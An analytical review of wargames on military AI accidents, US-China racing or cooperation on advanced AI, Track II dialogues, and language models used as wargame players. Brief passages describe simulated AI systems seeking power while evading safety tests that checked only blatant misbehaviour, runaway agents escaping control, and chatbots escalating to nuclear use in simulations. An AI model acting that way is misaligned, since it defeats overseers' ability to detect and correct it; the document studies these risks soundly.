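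A person who approves each shot helps only if that person checks the machine's work. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. Cadets judged what a target was, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The study compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries, similar in age and education, who had done the same task. The cadets were less likely than the public to follow the algorithm when they should not have, or to reject it when they should have followed it.

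West Point teaches all cadets about AI and about decisions with grave consequences, but Kahn and colleagues caution that their study cannot prove this teaching made the difference. Only 45 percent of the cadets invited took part, and they worked on an imaginary target without the fatigue and fear of the sailors in Hoover's scenario. Kahn and colleagues also cite earlier work on automation, which found that people make more errors by trusting a system blindly when it is consistently accurate than when its performance varies. A weapon that is right 99 times in 100 may therefore need human approval least often but get the least careful approval when it needs it. Hoover's teams chose human control as a safeguard, but the game had no operator whose attention could lapse.

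Distrust of AI may also give way when a crisis gets bad enough. In *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea*, Schneider describes her earlier wargame on cyber operations and nuclear weapons. Organisers put players on the brink of nuclear war, with no good way to win or de-escalate, and gave them a new cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command systems. Players learned from the briefing that nobody knew how far the weapon's effects would reach or how long they would last, but they dismissed the uncertainty and used it. Those who knew least about nuclear strategy were the most inclined to do so.

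In the first move of the AI game, by contrast, the militia has shot at one helicopter and hurt nobody, so a team can reject a faster weapon without feeling it has given up its only way out. Its caution is not evidence of how the same players would act if ships were sinking. Schneider also warns of the opposite mistake, in which users lose all trust in a system and may be unable to act when they need to. An accident like the one in Hoover's script could cause that loss of trust.

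### How to test whether restraint survives an accident

After an accident, teams could abandon restraint by handing more of the firing to machines or by using more force against the rival. A better experiment would measure both. In the published form of the Hoover game, teams choose a firing setting in the first move, but the second move has no tick-box for it. As a first step, organisers could repeat the question after the accident to see how many teams tightened control, loosened it or left it unchanged.

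They would also need teams that had no accident. After the first move, the organisers could assign each team at random to one of four versions of the next three days:

1. The harassment continues, and nobody dies.
2. The AI system fires on the militia and kills a stated number of people.
3. A sailor fires on the militia by hand and kills the same number.
4. A missile hits an American destroyer while an operator is deciding whether to approve the shot that would have stopped it.

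Teams whose scenario includes no deaths provide the baseline that the Hoover game lacks. If teams respond the same way to the sailor's mistake and the machine's, the danger lies in accidents during a standoff, whatever their cause. The Forge, an Australian military website, summarises wargames in which the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg made a similar comparison. Players retaliated less strongly for the loss of a drone than for the loss of a crewed aircraft in similar situations. Lin-Greenberg varied whether the aircraft had a crew, while the experiment here would vary whether a person or a machine made the mistake.

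The accident should also match the setting each team chose. If a team chose automatic fire, the software would shoot by itself. If a team required approval, the software would recommend a militia boat as a target and a tired operator would approve it. Players who had asked for human control would then face a failure that can happen under human control, instead of one caused by software overriding their orders. Organisers could keep China's response the same for everyone, since they already know that it matters.

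Asking the question twice would reduce the number of players needed, provided that teams are fairly consistent. Let r be the correlation between a team's answers before and after, which is 0 if the first answer gives no clue to the second and 1 if it predicts it perfectly. With n teams in each group,

smallest detectable difference ≈ 2.8 × √((1 − r) / n)

This is the formula for how much more one group changes its answers than another. When r is 0.5, an exercise with 24 teams per group can detect a difference of 40 points, so repeating the question brings no gain. When r is 0.8, it can detect a difference of about 26 points. To detect 20 points at that level of consistency, organisers would need about 39 teams per group, or some 350 players to compare the AI accident with the version in which nobody dies. All four versions would take about 700 players. Hoover had already attracted about 300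 by the time of Schneider's interview.

The fourth version is the hardest test of restraint because teams lose a destroyer while waiting for a person to decide whether to fire. If the argument from speed is right, those teams will switch to automatic fire next time. If most of them still left the decision to a person, that would be much better evidence that leaders keep control of these decisions than a unanimous choice to do so in a session where waiting did no harm.

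## Whether an AI disaster leads rivals to cooperate or to race

In Hoover's game, an American weapon kills Chinese militia members, but an AI disaster could also hurt both powers at once or frighten both about what might come next. Some researchers expect a shared disaster to bring rivals together, because neither could contain the danger alone. Others expect it to make each side more afraid of falling behind or being attacked, so that both develop AI faster and trust each other less. Exercises about advanced AI development offer some evidence, although most begin with a race and few include a disaster.

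### Why a disaster could push either way

RAND described a cooperative outcome in "The Corked Bottle", one of its eight possible futures for AGI, in which the world halts AGI development after AI malfunctions on a large scale (summarised in geopolitic.ro, 2025). Until rival governments have seen the damage from such a disaster, the danger is only a forecast, and each can suspect the other of exaggerating it to slow everyone else down. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for the United States and China. If they are right, a disaster would only have to convince leaders that restraint is already in their countries' interest.

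The opposite expectation draws on "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexander Wang proposed in 2025. It holds that a state that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sets out the reasoning. If the United States were about to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) on its own, China would sabotage the project to avoid losing all power over its future, and Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Supporters conclude that the two countries should advance slowly together, each under threat of sabotage by the other.

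An accident would be dangerous in such a world because an attack would look exactly like a malfunction. A laboratory whose system failed would have good reason to suspect its rival, and the rival might strike first because it expected retaliation for something it had not done. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead.

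A disaster can also make the technology more attractive to rivals. If an AI system escaped its owners' control and shut down a country's ports, navies would see what a controlled system could do to an enemy.

The disaster might also change policy in only one country. Cass-Beggs and da Mota mention the Three Mile Island nuclear accident, after which many Americans rejected nuclear energy. If an AI accident turned American voters against AI while China kept developing it, the United States would slow down alone, and its security officials would probably resist for that reason.

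### How much trust restraint requires

RAND's game-theoretic paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* finds that competition and instability worsen when AGI might produce "wonder weapons" or when either side can strike first. Shared dangers, such as misuse or loss of control, could instead create conditions for cooperation. Another RAND model treats the decision to speed up as a trade-off between the perceived benefit of being first and the perceived risks.

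A much simpler game shows what a disaster would have to change to affect whether rivals race. Suppose the United States and China each choose to race or to hold back. If only one races, it gains an advantage A and the other loses the same amount. If either races, there is a probability q of a disaster that lowers each country's payoff by D. Each cell gives the American payoff and then the Chinese one.

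| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 0; 0 | −A − qD; A − qD |
| **US races** | A − qD; −A − qD | −qD; −qD |

If China races, the United States does better by racing too, since holding back would not prevent the disaster and would cost it A. If China holds back, the United States should do the same only when qD, the expected harm, is larger than A. American leaders cannot be sure what China will do. If they put the probability that it will hold back at s, holding back is the better choice only when

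s > A / (qD)

If the advantage from racing is 10 and the damage from a disaster is 100, leaders who think a disaster has a 5 percent chance of happening expect a harm of 5, and they will race however much they trust China. An accident that raises their estimate to 20 percent raises the expected harm to 20, and they should then hold back if they are more than 50 percent sure China will too. But if the accident also persuades them that the technology is twice as powerful as they thought, the advantage from racing rises to 20, and no amount of trust is enough to justify holding back.

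The game assumes that a second racer adds nothing to the danger. If a second racer made a disaster much more likely, holding back could be the better choice even for a government with little trust in its rival. The table also leaves out that real governments can attack each other's laboratories. But the formula shows that the outcome depends on the players' beliefs about how much the winner would gain, how dangerous the technology is, and whether the rival would keep its word.

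### Exercises that staged a disaster

The clearest support for cooperation comes from RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise. Smith and colleagues report that all four groups wanted to work with China once they knew that uncontrolled agents were attacking. The agents were already at large, so the United States had little to gain from racing. All the players were on the American side, so the exercise shows that they would have asked China for help but did not test whether China would have agreed.

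The Viral Uplift scenario by Shenk and colleagues combines a shared disaster, the pandemic, with a race for similar weapons. This is what the pessimists expect, but the organisers wrote the race into the scenario rather than leaving it to the players. A better test would have players representing the rival governments learn of the pandemic and then decide whether to start their own weapons programmes.

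### When the shock is a rival's success

The shocks in Two Moonshots are China's plan to reach AGI and an American company's claim to have already reached it, rather than an accident. In response, players often recommended more capital investment and looser energy regulation for American AI companies. They also considered giving the companies' laboratories access to sensitive or even classified data.

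Predd and colleagues found that players disagreed about whether to worry more about falling behind China or about threats to humanity, and about how much the first country to reach AGI would gain. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to counter China's progress or speed up America's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players' views on the gains from reaching AGI first also affected how seriously they took measures that might help American companies but destabilise relations with China.

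Everyone in a session had the same briefing, so much of this disagreement probably came from views the players already held. A real disaster would reach people who were divided in the same way. It would give those already worried about safety another reason to seek a deal, but the important question is whether it would change anyone else's mind. Two Moonshots cannot answer that, because its second turn introduced a breakthrough, not a failure. If RAND added a third turn in which the new system caused serious harm, it could see which players changed sides.

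Players who expected whoever came first to gain a large advantage also wanted to act faster, in ways that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those procedures give officials time to check whether a company has really built AGI, which players in every camp would need to know. Skipping them for fear of losing a race can therefore make it harder to judge whether there is a race.

Players in RAND's Cyber Surprise exercise, who had to respond to a Chinese lead in AI, favoured aggressive action, including acquiring or disrupting the Chinese model. Supporters of MAIM expect China to respond to an American lead in much the same way. Stealing or disrupting a model is far short of war, so the result is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's view that war over AGI is improbable. But it suggests another way an accident could happen, because sabotage can leave a powerful system running in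 a damaged state, and the country that owns it might never find out why it went wrong.

### Intelligence Rising

The longest record of play comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about the race to build advanced AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games played from September 2020 to July 2024. The games lasted four to five hours on average, and most had 8 to 12 players. Two teams usually represent the United States and China, and two more represent technology companies.

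In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research. Teams choose without knowing what the others are doing, and can keep some of their choices secret afterwards. A facilitator then works out the results of all the choices together and tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power. The game moves towards "radically transformative AI", which would change society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. Each team has its own victory conditions, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

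The game includes accidents but does not start with one. Players can spend their actions on reducing "concerns", which are harmful consequences of AI that the designers wrote into the game, and the facilitator decides how safe an advanced system turns out to be. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say that unexpected crises could dramatically alter the course of AI, but they do not compare games with and without accidents in any of the twelve recurring patterns they identify.

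The patterns mostly fit the pessimistic expectation:

- Companies usually side with their own government, which produces an American bloc and a Chinese one.
- The bloc that is losing often uses military force to stop the other from deploying its most advanced AI.
- Technology companies stress safety when they talk to governments, but often neglect it internally.
- Cooperation usually needs governments to step in, for example by nationalising a company or forming a partnership with it.
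- Even after teams agree to slow down, trust is hard to establish and deception is common.

Good outcomes nevertheless almost always required rivals to coordinate. Over the years, the facilitators became more worried that fear about AI could cause a war between states. They also came to think that an agreement should guarantee the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments, and became more willing to accept China "winning" under such a guarantee. In the formula, the guarantee makes A smaller. A government that expects to survive in second place has less reason to race, whether or not there has been a disaster.

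In at least 25 of the 43 games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to. All five games at conferences took place at gatherings of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to be very concerned about AI. These players already believed the technology was dangerous before any simulated accident, and many raced anyway, which suggests that concern alone is not enough to produce cooperation.

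However, the game gives players good reasons to race. It begins with a competition, sets victory conditions and lets teams act in secret, so some of the deception comes from the rules. The evidence is also weaker than 43 games might suggest. Three facilitators, who had designed the game and judged the players' moves, wrote down what they remembered and grouped their answers with a colleague's help. They had filled in a form after only 17 of the games, so words such as "often" and "usually" rest partly on memory. One facilitator's idea of how a government would react may also have shaped many of the endings.

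### Two sessions with a different country in favour of a pause

The AI Futures Project, an American research group, uses exercises to develop written scenarios as well as to train people. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) drew partly on wargames for a story about superhuman AI with two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", that start from roughly the same premises. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026) used tabletop exercises to design "Plan A", in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040. Under this plan, all AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction", a threat to each other's computing power.

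A player in two of the project's exercises later compared them. In one, close to Plan A, the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than the players expected it to be in reality. It led an international agreement to pause development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the worried and competent government, and it regarded both human extinction and American dominance through AI as unacceptable. The other players behaved as they thought their real counterparts would. China could not secure a pause, and the AI systems won easily.

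The difference was bargaining power. The United States had far more computing power and more international influence. When it proposed a pause, China would have lost the race without one, so almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future was attractive. When China proposed one, the United States could refuse and expect to win. China could not even persuade trading partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they feared opposing Washington. On this account, a disaster could be enough to bring about cooperation if it frightened the leader, but would achieve little if it frightened only the country in second place.

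A disaster also has to be visible before it can change anyone's mind. In the session in which China was cautious, the AI systems sought power within some ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests mainly checked for blatant misbehaviour, which those systems avoided, so the tests raised no alarm. The failure that might have given China's argument some weight was under way, but nobody had evidence of it.

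In the exercise, conventional missile strikes suddenly destroyed data centres and much of the world's computing power with them. This slowed the race but made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips and the territory over which the two powers were most likely to fight, even more valuable. A month of Taiwan's production was now a larger share of the world's remaining computing power.

The comparison is only suggestive because each version was played once. Another player represented the AI systems and drew their goals from a range that included harmless and dangerous ones, so the two sessions may have differed in more than who wanted a pause. The cautious China also had little time, because play started about nine months before superintelligence, and one organiser thought China could have pressed for a deal more aggressively. Repeating both versions with the same AI goals and an earlier start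 would show how much the choice of leader mattered.

### The Canadian scenario day

Officials and experts at the 2025 workshop in Ottawa discussed two separate futures, one in which AI superpowers compete and one with an uncontrollable superintelligence. The organisers proposed international cooperation for both, to reduce the risk of war in the first and to prevent anyone from building such a system in the second.

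The workshop did not simulate an accident during the discussion or require anyone to make a move, so it is evidence of what participants thought governments should do but cannot show whether rivals would do it. The organisers had also sent out a background paper on the scenarios and their implications beforehand. The government that invited the participants is not leading the race, which makes it easy to recommend restraint by the leaders.

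Workshop participants suggested arms-control agreements among the leading AI powers, but also protocols for "scaled and predictable sabotage and retaliation", so that a hostile act would be less likely to lead to sudden escalation. These protocols would combine cooperation with fear, since the rivals would agree in advance on how to sabotage and retaliate against each other. If the leading powers refused to cooperate, participants suggested that other governments lay the foundations for agreements those powers could join later. In the AI Futures session, however, even governments with an interest in a pause would not risk annoying the United States, which suggests that this plan could fail.

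### A channel between Washington and Beijing

Governments have begun to cooperate on AI without waiting for a disaster. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) observes that traditional nuclear arms control is in decline. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Meanwhile, concern about AI has generated momentum for cooperation, which has already made modest progress in reducing nuclear risks. This is evidence that rivals will talk without a catastrophe, although talking requires much less of them than giving up a lead.

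In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) examines whether talks between the two can build confidence. RAND's players had wanted such a back channel in place before any crisis with runaway agents, and organisers can now write one into their scenarios. They could give it to half the groups, chosen at random, and have live players on the Chinese side decide whether to answer and whether to tell the truth. Players should be free to lie, because telling the other side that an incident was an accident is useful only if they believe it.

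## Who plays China and Russia, and whether language models can stand in

Testing an incident channel between Washington and Beijing requires someone to play Beijing. In published exercises, China's moves have usually come from a script, a team of Americans or, more recently, an AI model, and Russia has hardly appeared. The results are good evidence of how American officials and analysts handle such a crisis, but weaker evidence about escalation, which depends on what both sides do.

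| Exercise | Who decided for China, Russia or a fictional rival |
|---|---|
| RAND, published 2020 | A live team |
| CSIS experiment, 2023 | The organisers' script |
| George Mason University, Taiwan, 2023 | The host institute's American staff |
| Hoover, American side, published 2024 | The organisers' script, in one of two versions |
| RAND's AGI series, 2025 | The briefing papers, with no opposing team |
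| Hoover, Chinese side, autumn 2025 | American political staffers and China specialists |
| Atlantic Council, November 2025 | A team drawn from former US officials, scholars and industry experts |
| George Mason University, Arctic, November 2025 | ChatGPT 4.0 |
| CSIS game for Congress, July 2026 | An AI agent, Red Kraken |

None of the organisers reports a Chinese or Russian official, serving or retired, among the players.

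In Hoover's two versions, players on the American side generally wanted a person to approve each shot, and every group of Americans playing China's leaders made the same choice. People in both countries may share this preference, or Americans may bring it to whichever side they play. A game with only American players cannot show which explanation is right.

### Planning from China's side at Syracuse

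In August 2025, 25 experts met at Syracuse University for two days to plan a Chinese campaign against Taiwan. Michaels and Williams designed the exercise, which was not about AI, and describe it in *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (2025). Most players were based in the United States. They included former officials of the State Department, the Defense Department, the CIA and the British Cabinet Office, and about half had expertise in China's armed forces or the Communist Party.

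Most of the players arrived expecting China to open a war with a surprise attack on American forces. Once they had to write China's plan themselves, they saw little sense in such an attack. If China left American forces alone, the United States might never enter the war, and a Chinese planner who follows American politics would know that. The players found it more plausible that China would strike Taiwan's military sites while offering generous terms of surrender.

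Michaels and Williams also note that designers who want Chinese and American forces to fight usually begin with a Chinese attack, because it is hard to bring the United States into the war any other way. Designers may therefore script some of a rival's aggression for convenience. In the CSIS experiment, for instance, Purple State had to keep attacking or there would have been no third round.

The newsletter Vermilion, which covers China's military, goes through the Syracuse account paragraph by paragraph in *Struggling Through the Problem Set*. It objects that American wargames routinely have a team that thinks as Beijing would, and that nobody from Taiwan seems to have taken part. It also calls graduated pressure "a very Washington-centric view". It argues that China's campaigns in Korea in 1950, India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979 began with as much force as possible, and that missiles falling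 on Taiwan would look like the start of a full invasion, whatever Beijing intended.

Michaels and Williams concede that their players had no access to classified Chinese plans and may have overcorrected. Role reversal showed the players that they had been assuming a Chinese first strike without thinking it through, but it could not show that their new picture of Beijing was any more accurate. Those players, mostly American experts, portrayed a cautious China. Three months later, in the Atlantic Council's game, another group made up mostly of American experts portrayed a reckless China that went to war over a frigate it only assumed the Americans had sunk.

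### What Chinese experts have played

Chinese experts have worked through scenarios about AI accidents, but in talks held for diplomacy. Since October 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Track II dialogues are talks between unofficial experts from rival countries, often with their governments' knowledge. The dialogue had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

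Schneider, of the Hoover Institution, wrote many of the scenarios for the American side. She said in a 2025 Brookings webinar, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations*, that the dialogue began with simple hypothetical cases, such as the accidental use of an AI-enabled weapon. When the delegations could meet in person, Americans and Chinese played on the same team, working through a mistake by an AI-enabled system that threatened to escalate a conventional war. Schneider made sure the scenario didn't reveal which country had had the accident. At other times the Chinese side wrote the scenarios, and she found that the differences between the two sides' choices helped show what each most feared.

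Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part, recalled that nobody wanted events to get out of control and that almost everyone stressed keeping a human in the loop. This is some evidence that the preference Hoover found among Americans is not limited to them. But it is one participant's recollection, given at a public event, of a game in which Chinese players shared teams with Americans and represented no country. Games with mixed teams are good for finding dangers that both sides recognise, but because nobody in them plays the Chinese government, they cannot show how it would respond if an American machine killed Chinese sailors.

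One role-play did set two fictional countries, Green-Land and Blue-Land, against each other. In the scenario, which a former senior US official described in DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a faulty algorithm causes one country's weapon to hit an aircraft and kill a pilot from the other. The participants soon concluded that if this happened between the United States and China, nobody would believe an algorithm was to blame. A government could make that explanation credible only by having done extensive work beforehand on safety standards and on showing how its systems behave.

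The official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who until then had wanted to discuss broad principles. That is an American's account of what the Chinese learned, but the talks did move on to practical questions. Because neither government would let the other investigate an accident involving its own forces, the participants worked on standards for investigations. These would need to assure the other side that somebody had found the cause and that the weapon would stay out of service until engineers had fixed it. In December 2024, after nearly two years of discussion, American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed a white paper on testing military AI, CNAS's *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024).

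The same official remembered a Chinese counterpart who said that a safety level of 75 percent would be enough. Asked whether he could accept a 25 percent risk of an accident, the man replied, "What's the cost of that? One dead American?" He may have been joking, but if he wasn't, the remark is a reason to doubt that American players can guess what Chinese officers would tolerate. For comparison, Hoover's less accurate weapon was right 70 to 85 percent of the time.

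### What the Track II experts have published

Members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have also written about how an AI-triggered crisis would unfold. Sisson, in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, divides it into four phases:

1. **Initiation:** an AI-enabled system fails, or a government uses one in a provocative way, knowingly or not.
2. **Action:** the system does something that the other state can observe.
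3. **Effect:** people die, or the action damages equipment, infrastructure or the environment.
4. **Response:** the harmed state limits the damage, engages the other side's forces or retaliates.

If the response also relies on AI-enabled systems, any of them may fail too, and the cycle can start again. Sisson says nobody has an accepted way to estimate how likely any such crisis is. She suggests the two governments could instead rank the dangers by the number of scenarios in which each might occur, or by how soon the technology will be ready for use.

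Colin Kahl, who leads the American delegation, responds by proposing measures such as an agreement on how the two governments communicate when an AI-enabled platform causes unintended effects, and a pledge that a person must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. Sun Chenghao of CISS wants crisis channels to carry technical evidence that would help distinguish a genuine failure from an attack. He also suggests joint crisis simulations, and warns that in many systems the human only gives formal approval and has little chance to intervene.

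Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, focuses on mistrust. She writes that, from China's perspective, American export controls and investment screening look like an attempt to contain its development. Xiao and colleagues warn that governments may come to interpret system failures as hostile intent, which is close to the argument that the main danger is not knowing who or what acted. CISS's separate talks with European experts came closer to the argument about speed. *Summary and Key Outcomes* (CISS, 2026) covers four meetings in 2024 and 2025, including a scenario in which military software misidentifies civilian ships. It recommends slowing AI-assisted decisions at critical stages so that people have time to judge.

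These publications contain proposals but don't record the players' moves. A CISS notice (2025) about the 13th round, held in Dubai in November, lists two scenario exercises, one on threats from non-state actors and one on AI systems that behave inconsistently, but doesn't report what the participants decided. The dialogue may still have influenced policy. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* credits it with laying the groundwork for the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi on nuclear launch decisions. If Singer is right that neither leader would have considered anything else, the talks made less difference.

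The two delegations disagreed about AGI. Ryan Hass, who moderated the Brookings webinar, had the impression that Chinese colleagues were more sceptical about when it would arrive, or whether it would arrive at all. Dong Ting of CISS explained that many Chinese researchers and companies focus on improving practical systems. Lu writes in Xiao and colleagues that China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

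RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, by contrast, assumed that China was racing to reach AGI. If Chinese leaders doubt that AGI is close, they have less reason to race for it or to sabotage an American project. Scholars speaking in public have an interest in making their country's plans sound unthreatening. But an American who plays China in a game about AGI is likely to assume that Chinese leaders believe AGI is close, and they may not.

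### Russia

No NATO body, European institute or defence university appears to have published an exercise that simulates an AI failure during a crisis between NATO and Russia. The European exercises with the UK AI Security Institute dealt with criminals, and RAND's 2020 experiment with autonomous combat vehicles tested how well they fought in small battles. The nearest case is the Arctic game that George Mason University's National Security Institute ran in November 2025, in which an AI model played Russia, though the scenario included no AI failure.

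In one exercise, fifteen defence attachés and other military representatives from twelve allied countries played NATO, and ChatGPT 4.0 chose Russia's actions. In the scenario, a Russian drilling platform, escorted by warships, had anchored near Svalbard in waters where Norway has exclusive economic rights. The model's instructions assigned weights to Russian institutions, the greatest to the Putin regime. They also included a penalty for escalation, based on the risk of NATO retaliation, Chinese disapproval and instability at home.

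When Norway tried to board the platform, the model sent armed coast guard vessels to block the way and protested to the UN Security Council. It also banned exports of Arctic crude oil, released staged footage of the boarding and began deniable underwater operations. The attachés were split between pressing on and holding back for fear of losing the public argument.

The attachés and four specialists on Russia assessed the play afterwards. They recognised the preference for ambiguous pressure short of open war, but found the model's Russia too logical. It never made a direct nuclear threat, sent a personal message from one leader to another or did anything out of proportion. One specialist compared real Russian behaviour to a repeated game of chicken, and the group pointed to a fear of humiliation that can outweigh material costs. The model also lost credibility by justifying a safety zone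 with a treaty that provides for none, and by offering better terms on liquefied gas to Poland, which does not buy any from Russia.

The institute acknowledges that many of these faults came from the instructions. The penalty for escalation encouraged caution, and the prompt described Russia's institutions but not its leader's temperament. It also left out military intelligence, which is behind many of Russia's most aggressive covert operations. Participants noticed that the model raised the pressure step by step whatever NATO did, which makes it more like the script in the CSIS experiment, and less like a live opponent, than it first appears.

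An AI failure would be easy to add, for instance by having a NATO underwater drone ram one of the Russian escorts. Going by the specialists' description of Moscow, its leaders might hit back harder than the damage warranted because they cannot bear humiliation, or they might use the accident to demand concessions because they expect the West to prefer de-escalation. The allies would meanwhile have to agree on what to admit. In the Arctic game they had thirty minutes to reach a majority view, and countries could act alone if they failed. NATO itself decides by consensus, so one government that doubted the drone was at fault could delay the reply.

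### The Hoover comparison of people and models

Language models are attractive as players because they are cheap and always available. Several of the experiments that would settle open questions about AI crises need hundreds of people, and a model can play hundreds of games without anyone having to gather players in one place. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* argues that refusing to use AI to explore nuclear strategy would mean relying on narrower evidence and smaller samples. But War on the Rocks describes the results of a wargame as "fundamentally, human data". Researchers want to observe the players' professional beliefs and tolerance for risk, which their careers and cultures have shaped.

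Lamparth and colleagues used Hoover's Taiwan game to test whether language models choose as people do. They had three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) play the American advisers. In each game, a single model received the briefing and descriptions of six players, wrote out their discussion and then chose from the same 21 options the human teams had. The researchers ran 80 games for each set-up, ten for each of the eight combinations of weapon accuracy, crew training and Chinese posture.

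For about half the options, they found no significant difference between people and models in how often each chose them. The number was 16 of the 21 for GPT-3.5, ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Agreement in this sense is a loose standard. With 48 human teams and 80 simulated ones, and an option that about half of them choose,

smallest significant difference ≈ 1.96 × √(0.25 / 48 + 0.25 / 80) ≈ 0.18, or 18 percentage points

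A model could therefore choose an option 15 points more often than people did and still count as agreeing with them. The researchers also showed that the two groups' answers were more similar to each other than to random choices, but any player who had understood the briefing would meet that standard.

The models differed from people in how they used force. All three were more inclined to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets, but no more willing to let it fire by itself. After the accident, all three were more inclined to increase defence production. Adding the president's three priorities to the briefing affected the models differently. GPT-3.5 chose to fire at Chinese vessels more often, while GPT-4 chose two of the hold-fire orders less often but did not use the weapon more.

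The simulated discussions were poor because the imaginary advisers hardly engaged with one another and kept up what the paper calls a "farcical harmony". Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the team's choices.

That result is the strongest evidence against using a model to stand in for Beijing. If a model makes the same decisions whether it is playing pacifists or sociopaths, a prompt describing a Chinese general is unlikely to change them. The experiment did not test this directly, because the models played only Americans and the organisers wrote China's part.

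These findings come from three models that OpenAI has long since replaced, and later models may follow a character description much better. But agreement with human players was highest for the weakest of the three and lowest for the newest, so there is no reason to assume that a more capable model will behave more like a person.

### George Mason's Taiwan game

In December 2023 the National Security Institute adapted the same Hoover scenario for a game in which GPT-4 and a group of people each acted as the US National Security Council. The two teams did not interact. Institute staff played China against both at once, responding to each separately.

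The human council was more confrontational than GPT-4. It threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed wide sanctions and had American warships escort merchant vessels through the Taiwan Strait. Its diplomacy consisted mostly of setting red lines. GPT-4 proposed high-level talks and looked for legal remedies after an attack on an American satellite, while the human council called the attack an act of war. China backed down when it faced the human council, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of Taiwanese islands close to the mainland, in preparation for an invasion.

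The institute suggests that GPT-4's caution encouraged the Chinese team. The game supports this only weakly, because each council played once and the Chinese team overheard some of the human council's discussions. The institute also concedes that Americans playing China may have attributed their own way of thinking to Beijing. An American team playing China would naturally teach the lesson that firmness deters China.

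In the Virginia game, GPT-4 was more restrained than people, while Lamparth and colleagues warn that models can be more aggressive than people in almost the same crisis. The format may explain the difference, since Hoover's models chose options on a form and the Virginia model wrote free-form recommendations over several turns against live opponents. A single game is also a small sample. Whatever the reason, whether a model is more aggressive than people can vary even within one scenario.

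GPT-4 did better as a member of staff. It proposed plans that the human council had not considered for evacuating civilians, delivering humanitarian aid and countering Chinese propaganda, and the players said afterwards that they would probably have adopted many of them. It also did not answer some direct questions.

### Newer models and nuclear weapons

The American military tried replacing wargamers with computer models long before language models existed. According to research that Lamparth and colleagues cite, this made play more "rational" and also led to more use of nuclear weapons in the games.

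In February 2026 King's College London published a study of more recent chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, in simulated nuclear crises. *How AI could make wars go nuclear* reports that the models were extremely likely to make nuclear threats and use tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. The models tended to treat nuclear weapons as "legitimate strategic options, not moral thresholds". Schneider has had similar results when popular chatbots play her games.

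Other researchers answer that suitable prompts make models less inclined to escalate. The Arctic game fits that objection, since ChatGPT's instructions included a penalty for escalation and it never made a direct nuclear threat. If a few lines of prompt can move a model from restraint to nuclear use, a high rate of nuclear use reflects both the model and its instructions, and is little evidence of how any government would act. The scenario matters too. Human players in Schneider's earlier cyber game, put on the brink of nuclear war with no good way out, also turned to a dangerous weapon. Finding out how much of the chatbots' behaviour comes from the situation would require people to play the same scenario.

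In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) had AI players run two nuclear-armed states in a crisis over a border dispute. They say researchers do not know where the escalation in such games comes from and should find out. Until that is known, a model escalating when it plays China is not evidence that China would escalate.

### What players from both countries would settle

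In a fuller version of Hoover's game, organisers would randomly assign half the American teams and half the Chinese teams to play the United States, and the rest to play China. If Americans and Chinese made similar decisions when playing China, American stand-ins would be adequate for this kind of crisis. If Chinese teams gave the weapon more freedom or retaliated sooner, the existing results would show only how Americans play China. Chinese teams playing the United States would show how Chinese experts expect Washington to act, which may matter as much in a crisis as what Washington intends.

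Recruiting is the difficulty. The experiment would need about 430 people, half of them Chinese, to fill 24 teams in each of the four groups, and even then it could reliably detect only differences of about 40 percentage points between any two groups. The Dubai round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue brought together just over 30 people from the two countries. At about 15 Chinese participants a meeting, the experiment would need 14 meetings, as many as the dialogue has held since 2019, with nobody attending twice.

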